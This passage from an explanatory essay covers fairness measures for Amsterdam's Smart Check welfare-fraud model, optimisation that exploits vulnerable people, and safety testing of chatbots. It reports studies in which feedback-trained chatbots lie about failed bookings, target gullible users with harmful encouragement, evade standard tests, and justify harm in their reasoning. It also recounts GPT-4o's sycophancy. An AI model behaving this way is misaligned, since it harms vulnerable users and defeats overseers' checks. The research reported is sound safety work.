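Suppose the city improved the model until, in both groups, a third of flags were wrong and the model caught half of the cases that deserved investigation. The false positive rate would still be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 22% for Dutch applicants, because the base rates differ. The city could also make the false positive rates equal, but the model would then have to catch a smaller share of the deserving cases among non-Dutch applicants. If it caught 60% of the Dutch cases, it could catch only 36% of the non-Dutch ones.

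The false positive share and the false positive rate also conflict, for a simpler reason. Both count wrongful flags, but the share divides them by the whole group, while the rate divides them by only the people the model should not flag. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would flag 37% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 28% of innocent Dutch applicants. So the four measures in the table cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ and the model wrongly flags anyone.

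A team can improve on every measure of fairness at once if it can make the predictions more accurate, though the mathematics rules out a perfect score on all of them. Suppose a better model made half as many wrongful flags in each group and the same number of correct ones. The gap between groups would fall from 18.5 to 16.5 percentage points in the share flagged, from 4.0 to 2.0 in the false positive share, from 18.0 to 9.0 in the false positive rate, and from 6.3 to 4.7 in the false discovery rate. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias" by another. That trade-off becomes hard to avoid when a team only redistributes errors.

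The size of the conflict also depends on the base rates. Suppose that 6% of applications from one group and 8% from another deserve investigation, which is probably closer to ordinary conditions. If the model wrongly flags 5% of all applications from each group, the false positive rates are 5.3% and 5.4%, so in practice the city would not have to choose between those two measures. The false discovery rate can still differ. If the model has a false positive rate of 5% and catches half of the applications that deserve investigation in each group, about 61% of flags are wrong in the group with the lower base rate and 53% in the other.

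The same disagreement arose over COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. As Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that the program's predictions of reoffending were correct about equally often for Black and white defendants (63% and 59%). But among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk.

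All of these calculations assume that the reviewers' labels are correct. If reviewers were too quick to judge that non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation, some of the flags counted as correct were wrong. The false discovery rate was the only measure by which the model looked worse for Dutch applicants. It would be equal for the two groups if a little under one in ten of the flags counted as correct for non-Dutch applicants were reviewer errors, and none of those for Dutch applicants were.

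### What the city chose to equalise

Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials had considered how a needless investigation affects a person and wanted each group to carry an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured how efficiently the model made predictions and did not adequately reflect the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a choice of values, like the rules for weighing interests, and data can't settle it. A city that equalises the share flagged has decided that no group should face more suspicion than another, even if its applications contain more errors. Equalising the false discovery rate makes a flag equally likely to be wrong in every group, so investigators have no reason to take a flag on one group less seriously. Equalising the false positive rate gives innocent applicants in every group the same chance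 of being investigated. I think this last measure best fits the harm that worried Amsterdam, because innocent applicants are the ones who suffer needless investigations.

The false positive share does have a practical advantage. To calculate it, a city only has to check the people the model flagged and know how many people are in each group. The false positive rate also depends on how many of the unflagged applications were in order, and nobody normally checks those. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains that fraud investigators usually know the truth only about people they have already checked, so they can't reliably estimate the false positive rate without further assumptions. The remedy is to check a random sample, but some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed found this hard to justify because it means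 investigating people nobody suspects. When violations are rare, the sample must also be very large to find any.

Some organisations in those interviews first describe the possible harm in everyday language, then look for a measure that matches it. This order is sensible because a team that starts from a list of formulas may pick one without being able to explain why it suits the case. Weerts also points out that under Dutch equality law, selecting someone for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows. A city that equalises only wrongful flags could therefore still have to justify flagging one group more often, and no measure can replace a court's judgement of that justification.

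The people Smart Check would screen objected to the experiment itself. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

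By this formula, a low base rate can make most flags wrong. If 3% of applications were fraudulent, a model that caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged only 10% of the others would be wrong in 84% of its flags. This example overstates how often Smart Check's flags would be wrong, because Smart Check also looked for serious errors, which are more common than fraud. Still, all four fairness measures could be equal or nearly equal across groups in a system that mostly investigates innocent people. The council was asking whether the city should run the system at all, but the city treated the council's objections as advice about how to build it.

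### Reweighting the data

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the inputs did not prevent this, because other inputs can be correlated with them.

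The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers expected the city to cancel the project unless they could correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contains 100 people with a Western nationality, 47 of whom are labelled "investigation-worthy", and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom have that label. Across both groups the share is 53.5%. A common method counts each of the 47 as 53.5/47 = 1.14 cases and each of the 60 as 53.5/60 = 0.89. Each Western person without the label counts as 0.88 cases, and each non-Western person without it as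 1.16. Both groups then appear to have the same base rate, so an input that mainly reveals nationality is less useful to the model for predicting the label.

In testing, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the city's register entry from this period, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

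But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children, and Lighthouse Reports found the problem later. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew, as one might expect, since the rate had already been higher for Dutch applicants.

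Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned about effects like these. He wrote to officials that reweighting might help migrants on average while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes.

Reweighting also assumes a particular reason for the differences between groups in the data. If past investigators were harder on migrants, reweighting corrects a distortion. But it hides a real difference if migrants do make more mistakes on the forms, perhaps because Dutch is not their first language, and a clearer form would then help them more. Nobody can tell from the dataset alone which explanation is right. As Weerts notes, that requires knowing how people collected the data and what the label meant to them.

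### The live pilot

Between June and August 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on incoming applications (the register gives the dates as April to July). The whole pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

The model failed to meet its main aims. It flagged more people than before, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. Both biases had reversed since the first test and now matched the direction of the caseworkers' biases.

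Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low, which fits the calculation about the score of 0.56. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversal of the biases is harder to explain. The weights came from past investigations, and a correction that balances errors in one set of people may overcorrect or undercorrect in another.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 146 wrongful flags for women and 120 for men. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. The 22% gap is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias against women than it appears. But the results gave the city no grounds for calling the model fair, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot,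 accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

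### Did the safeguards work?

One reading is that they did. The city measured bias before the launch, compared the model with its caseworkers, tried it on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were bad. It also let outsiders check its work.

Rotterdam did far less. From about 2018 to 2021 it used a model with 315 inputs to rank people who were already receiving welfare. In an average year, it selected about 1,000 people from the top 10% for investigation. According to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), the inputs included whether the person was a woman, how well she spoke Dutch, how many children she had and how old she was when the first was born. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city's own evaluation found that the model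 was little better than choosing people at random.

Anyone who knew some Dutch welfare history could have seen the danger before the launch by reading Rotterdam's list of inputs, as van Schie and colleagues argue. Every agency should check its list this way, since it takes little effort. The check would not have been enough in Amsterdam, where the model was still biased after the designers had deliberately removed the kind of inputs that made Rotterdam's model dangerous.

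Amsterdam's formal reviews also missed the problem, and the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The pilot revealed the failure because it compared the model's flags with what human reviewers found in new applications. If the safeguards worked, it was mostly because of that test and an official who was willing to act on it. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. A city under less political scrutiny might have continued the project.

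Amnesty International draws the opposite lesson and calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. It argues that data from past enforcement always reflects social inequality, so a model trained on it will keep directing suspicion at the same groups. It believes fairness measures can at best spread the harm more evenly. It also says it knows of no public evaluation in which a system for detecting welfare fraud predicted well.

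The argument about biased data is a strong reason to distrust a model's labels, but it applies to caseworkers too. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to it was also a decision. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias in the human process. Van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so, but she does not accept that this justified building the model.

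Amnesty International objects to judging people by their resemblance to others, and this objection would have applied even if the Smart Check pilot had gone perfectly. Profiling singles people out based on group statistics, before anything they have done suggests fraud. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

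The pilot can't settle this disagreement. It tested one model with a badly chosen threshold, so it does not rule out a fair and accurate one. But the city had far more expertise, money and goodwill than many agencies will have, and it still could not show that its model was better than the caseworkers. An agency that wants to try again should have to show that its system is better than caseworkers before the system affects anyone's claim, and should decide in advance which results would end the project.

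De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Weerts describes a similar system, in which an employee checks each flagged case before the agency contacts the person. A wrongful flag then takes up some staff time and may lead to an unnecessary letter. Overlooking someone who is entitled to money is the more serious error, so the agency would compare the share of entitled people the system misses in each group.

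## How optimisation can exploit vulnerable people without anyone intending it

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores best on a chosen measure, such as profit or user ratings. A thorough search is likely to find any human weakness that raises the score, so a system can harm people by succeeding at the goal its developers gave it, even if nobody intended the harm. Smart Check, by contrast, harmed people partly because it predicted badly.

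### A search that favours unethical strategies

*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) uses probability theory to explain why this happens. Its example is software that sets insurance prices. An insurer has legitimate reasons to charge customers differently, but it can also profit from their psychology or their reluctance to shop around. For instance, just by following a pattern in the sales data, the software might raise renewal prices for people who have recently lost a spouse, because few of them compare offers that month.

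The software estimates an apparent return, A(s), for each strategy s. Some strategies also carry an expected future penalty, C(s), such as a fine, compensation or a boycott, which the software knows nothing about. Leaving aside ordinary forecasting errors, the true return is

T(s) = A(s) − C(s).

Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if its expected penalty, C(s), is above zero. Suppose two strategies would each earn £100 per customer after penalties, but one carries an expected penalty of £20. Software that ignores penalties values the ethical strategy at £100 and the unethical one at £120, so it chooses the unethical one. The same happens on average across many strategies, provided that ethical and unethical strategies are equally profitable after penalties.

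Penalties also differ in size, so apparent returns vary more among unethical strategies than among ethical ones. The software uses only the highest-scoring strategy, and the more variable group produces more of the extreme scores.

### How much the search raises the risk

Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical, and p the probability that the software chooses one of them. The unethical odds ratio compares the odds after the search with the odds of picking an unethical strategy at random:

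Υ = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [η/(1 − η)].

A ratio of 1 means the search adds no risk. How far the ratio rises above 1 depends on how common extreme returns are. In a fat-tailed distribution, very high returns are rare but still occur. In the Pareto distribution, a standard example, the share of strategies earning more than x falls in proportion to x^(−ν), so a larger ν means a thinner tail.

Suppose that unethical returns are spread out 1 + γ times as widely as ethical ones. An unethical strategy then exceeds a high value x as often as an ethical one exceeds x/(1 + γ), which makes it (1 + γ)^ν times as likely to get there. When the software searches a very large number of strategies, the winner has to reach a very high value, and the odds ratio approaches

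Υ = (1 + γ)^ν.

With ν = 7 and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.5⁷, or about 17. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the odds of picking one at random are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The search multiplies these odds by 17 to give 0.90, so the chance of choosing an unethical strategy is 0.90/1.90, or about 47%. If γ is only 0.05, the ratio is 1.4 and the chance is about 7%.

With thin-tailed returns, such as those on a bell curve, the ratio keeps growing and the chance tends to 1. This is because the best strategies have similar returns, so a small advantage decides the winner. If unethical returns are 20% more spread out, an unethical strategy is about five times as likely as an ethical one to score more than three standard deviations above the average. It is about 14 times as likely to score more than four above, and about 54 times as likely to score more than five above.

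The ratio grows slowly, so Beale and colleagues also simulated a search through 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. The table gives the chance that the best-scoring strategy was unethical. One unit is the standard deviation of the bell curve.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Bell curve | Fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Average higher by half a unit | 41% | 20% |
| Returns 20% more spread out | 54% | 34% |
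| Both | 87% | 50% |

### Inspecting the top-scoring strategies first

The same mathematics helps detect unethical strategies. Checking 10,000 pricing strategies by hand would cost too much, but an insurer can rank them by apparent return and have people review the top 200. Unethical strategies concentrate in this group, which is also where the software is most likely to find the strategy it uses. Beale and colleagues give a formula for estimating the share of all strategies that are unethical from the share among the top ones. If half of the top strategies are unethical and the odds ratio is 17, only about one in 18 of all strategies is unethical, so a random check would find far fewer.

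Even if most of the top 200 strategies are ethical, however, the best one may not be. In the simulation where unethical strategies had both advantages under a bell curve, they made up 39% of the top 200 on average, but the best strategy was unethical 87% of the time. Beale and colleagues warn against treating such estimates as precise, and suggest that in very large searches the optimisation itself may have to reject unethical outcomes explicitly.

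The inspectors also have to recognise exploitation. A higher price for customers who pay by post may look like a charge for handling paper, so somebody has to check which customers still pay that way.

### Harm that carries no penalty

The principle defines "unethical" by expected penalties, which leaves a serious gap for anyone trying to protect vulnerable people. A customer with dementia may overpay for years without noticing, and have no relative who checks the bills. If nobody will ever complain, sue or organise a boycott, C(s) is zero and the strategy counts as ethical. Adding expected penalties to the software's objective wouldn't help this customer either, because overcharging her would still be profitable.

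Regulators can partly close the gap by imposing penalties on behalf of people who cannot act for themselves. Beale and colleagues cite $276 billion in fines and compensation that Western banks incurred for misconduct, including $62 billion over payment protection insurance. Those cases predate the use of AI, but they show penalties can be large once someone notices the harm.

A team could instead define an unethical strategy as one that harms people. The formula for the odds ratio would still apply if harmful strategies had higher or more variable apparent returns, but the team would have to show that they did, because many harmful strategies lose money.

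The calculation also assumes that strategies are independent, whereas many real ones are similar to each other. If all 500 unethical strategies among 10,000 are minor variations on one trick, they have roughly one chance of coming first instead of 500. With ν = 7 and γ = 0.5, the probability that one of them wins then falls from 47% to about 0.2%. If the ethical strategies are the similar ones, the risk rises instead. Beale and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose estimating how many effectively independent strategies a search contains. The 47% is best read as an illustration of how a search can magnify a small risk. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system learns to exploit people.

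### A chatbot that learned whom to encourage

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of such unintended exploitation in language models. Developers commonly improve a chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Paid annotators have traditionally supplied the ratings. User ratings, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, cost nothing and show what customers like, so companies have good commercial reasons to train on them.

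The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In most of the experiments, another copy of the model simulated the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. After each round of training, they repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

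When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It told users that a failed booking had gone through, because admitting the error earned poor ratings. It also left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

The more important experiment used therapy-style conversations about problems such as drinking, gambling and theft. Only 2% of the users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model saw notes on each user, which suggested that the 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. It learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

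In a version where 10% of users were such users, the researchers gave the trained model the same message twice, changing only the notes about the user. The message came from a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small dose. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it congratulated him on staying clean and offered to help him find other ways to cope.

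Removing the word "gullible" did not solve the problem. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were open to harmful encouragement, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour to tell the two groups apart. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it could still distinguish the groups from the conversation, but less accurately. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behaviour and in 20% of conversations with users who did not.

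### Why the usual tests and remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests on the trained models. The tests for sycophancy, or excessive agreement, check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. A toxicity test counts how often a model completes sentences offensively. On these tests, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

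None of the test questions resembled the conversations in which the model misbehaved. Even in typical conversations, the model would have behaved acceptably 98% of the time. Testing groups of users separately would reveal the difference, but only if the testers knew which groups to separate, and few testers would think to group users by favourite colour.

The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

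They also had another language model review the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but some borderline conversations passed the filter, and the model could still learn from them to encourage people. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users could not see the booking errors.

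Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer searching that reasoning for hostile intent would therefore usually have found expressions of concern for the user instead.

### Whether simulated users are good evidence

All the users in these conversations were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful encouragement. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would do so, or how often commercial chatbots exploit people.

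Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to give such ratings, which seems plausible. People like to hear that they are right, and they often rate a conversation before its consequences appear. Repeating the experiment with people in treatment for addiction would be unethical. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators about whether answers were correct. The stakes in that study were lower, but Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually has more information about its users.

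This is good support for the mechanism, and the researchers found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. The research does not show how strong the effect is outside the laboratory. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking to a Chai Research chatbot. However, most companies disclose little about their training, so nobody can properly compare these platforms with the rest.

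### When the model cannot tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers keep information about users out of the training to try to prevent targeting. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be empathetic in conversations with simulated users, and used the users' emotional reactions as ratings. Some users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from none to half.

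They then showed the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model cleared about 34% of the at-fault posters of any blame. This share rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in the training. It barely changed when the training included no such users.

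The models could still tell the two kinds of poster apart about as well as before, but they had become more inclined to approve of everyone. Asking for honesty hardly helped. When validation-seekers made up about a quarter or a half of a model's training, wrongful reassurance rose by 11 points for posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request.

When the model could see each user's wish during training, it mostly learned to target particular users, as in the earlier experiment. It told at least 96% of the posters who wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not this was true, and became stricter with the others. Hiding information about users therefore replaces a severe harm to a few people with a milder one to many. If the trend holds for small groups, a 2% minority whose wish for validation is hidden would raise the rate of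 wrongful reassurance by less than one percentage point. That increase is small for any one person, but it would also affect people who sincerely want to know whether they are mistreating their partner.

The standard sycophancy and empathy tests did not detect this change either. Zhang and colleagues also examined six empathetic models released by other teams. Five were more likely than the models they were built from to reassure at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, but they differed from those models in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The main experiments were also limited because the users were again simulated and the models gave only one reply to each post.

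### What real users approve of

Evidence from real conversations supports the assumption that some people reward replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. This risk generally rose with the user's vulnerability.

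In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model, which predicts ratings and guides training, also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, although its developers had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness. These results don't prove that approval caused the risky replies. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may simply want to defer to the chatbot. But the finding makes the simulated users seem more realistic.

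On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were using. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

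OpenAI's checks before the launch resembled those that failed in the laboratory. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. As evidence that training on approval can change a chatbot for the worse, this episode is stronger than a simulation, though OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report results for vulnerable users separately.

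### How developers responded

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user ratings are good. The second promise matters more, because ratings had outweighed the testers' doubts. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help users who later regret what a chatbot encouraged them to do, but it should do less for dependent users who remain satisfied.

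*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models, treats sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval and argues for optimising users' well-being instead. This is a better goal, but well-being takes longer to measure, and a model could learn to influence how people report it.

Other developers still optimise for engagement, meaning how often and how much people use a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot model for Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers found that models predicting whether a user would click thumbs-up were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to click the button at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so training on those predictions would have rewarded flattery. The developers used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

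The developers became more cautious after the twelfth version. Their scoring model rated that version's replies above those of the previous version about 71% of the time on user conversations, but use per active user fell by 2.9%. They concluded that training had exploited errors in the scoring model, and decided to keep this percentage below 65% for later versions. The limit is a sensible safeguard against a misleading score. But the developers noticed the problem because engagement had fallen, and that sign would have been missing if a version had increased engagement by exploiting lonely people.

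An average also doesn't show whose use increased. Suppose that 98 out of 100 people use a chatbot for half an hour a week and two use it for five hours. If those two double their use and nobody else changes, average use rises by 17%. The developers also ran each comparison for only a week, which is too short to see whether someone was gradually giving up their friends. The main characteristics they tracked include the chatbot's tone, emojis and refusals, but not users' loneliness or dependence.

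Lawsuits may make such harm more expensive. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous advice (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for different ages, including parental controls, and is working on more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent findings.

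If the states win, companies will have reason to count some of the penalties that Beale and colleagues' hypothetical software left out. But somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can sue over it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which people adopted delusions that Claude confirmed, then ended relationships or lost money. Most still believed what Claude had told them, and some thanked it.

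## Testing chatbots and advice systems with vulnerable users in mind

Standard tests did not detect the laboratory chatbots that learned to target a few of their users. Better test questions would solve only part of the problem, because the safety of advice also depends on who receives it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lose weight without going to a gym or buying an expensive diet plan. The chatbot suggests weighing yourself once or twice a week, measuring your waist every two weeks and, if nothing changes, eating 150 to 200 fewer calories a day. This is ordinary advice for a healthy adult, but weighing and measuring can trigger a relapse in a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer tells people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only after all the instructions.

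A vulnerable person and a more secure one could type exactly the same question. If a test grades only the question and the answer, the graders have to assume some kind of reader, usually a fairly healthy and secure one. Reporting the results for each group separately doesn't help unless the team adds details about the users, because the questions alone don't show who is asking.

### Judging an answer with and without the user's circumstances

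The weight-loss example comes from *Safe for Whom?*, in which Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to measure how much the user's circumstances matter. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, and used a language model to turn them into general questions that anyone might ask. They kept 48 questions on eight topics, such as debt, drinking and caring for a parent.

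People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. They considered income, debt, illness, isolation and similar factors, and gave the most vulnerable clients several problems that made each other worse. The researchers chose three profiles at each level for each topic. They then asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions without including any personal details.

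Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it. It did this once for a generic user and again for users with particular profiles.

| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
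| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Without a profile, the score was always between the scores for users with low and medium vulnerability, so the generic user was in effect someone with few serious problems.

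Real users often mention their circumstances, which might let a chatbot adjust its advice. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five personal details to each question. They asked regular chatbot users which details they would be likely to disclose, and professionals which ones mattered most for safe advice. The two lists were very similar, and it made little difference which one they used. With five details, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between scores given with and without the full profile narrowed from about two points to 1.3 or 1.4 for health questions and 0.7 to 0.9 for finance questions.

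These numbers are less reliable than they appear because the instructions for judging with a profile said that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower". The instructions could therefore account for up to half of the original two-point drop, and for most or all of the gap that remained after disclosure. Kempermann and colleagues also did not validate the judge against human experts. Newer models have replaced all three chatbots, so the scores don't describe current products.

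Readers can check the individual cases without trusting the scores, and some cases are stronger than others. The danger to the 17-year-old is clear. In the other published case, a delivery driver with two children, $3,500 of credit card debt and no savings asks what to do with a small inheritance. The chatbot tells him to put it in a savings account while he thinks, which Kempermann and colleagues call financially damaging. But it then tells him to pay off high-interest debt. If the card charges 20% and the account pays 4%, each month he delays paying off the full debt costs him about $47. That matters to someone earning $18,000 a year, but it is far less serious than a relapse into anorexia.

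### What real users had already revealed

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied a similar method to real people. They paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A judge model scored each conversation on its own, then again with a summary of what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations.

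The judge rated 21% to 26% of the conversations as high-risk in isolation, depending on the country. Adding the summary raised this share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe were unsafe for the person asking. Conversations about fitness were among the safest in isolation but among the riskiest once the judge had information about the user's health.

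This answers the objection that researchers invented the vulnerable users, but the judge was again a language model using the same scoring scheme. The study gave each conversation the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to count as high-risk. It did not follow up to see who came to harm, so the scores measure only risk.

Newer models were not clearly safer. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked the later models harder questions, so the rise doesn't prove the models got worse, but it is a good reason not to assume an upgrade has fixed the problem.

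Telling a chatbot about an illness can make its answers safer, though not equally for everyone. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. The models gave high-risk answers about twice as often when they saw only the question as when they also saw a short personal profile, even though many questions contained clues such as slang for a target weight. Profiles that mentioned an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 percentage points.

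The models' answers also depended on the race, gender and especially body size in the profile. Wang and colleagues think this fits a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. If they are right, a heavy man who describes the same illness may get less protection. Testers should therefore vary these traits while keeping the illness and the question the same.

### How risk builds up over a conversation

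Testing a chatbot one answer at a time misses much of the risk to someone who talks to it every night. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, a 20-reply conversation would have a 33% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. The replies are not independent, because each one affects what the user writes next.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, introduced a test of longer conversations called SIM-VAIL. A language model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The user also has one of six intents:

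- to have a belief confirmed
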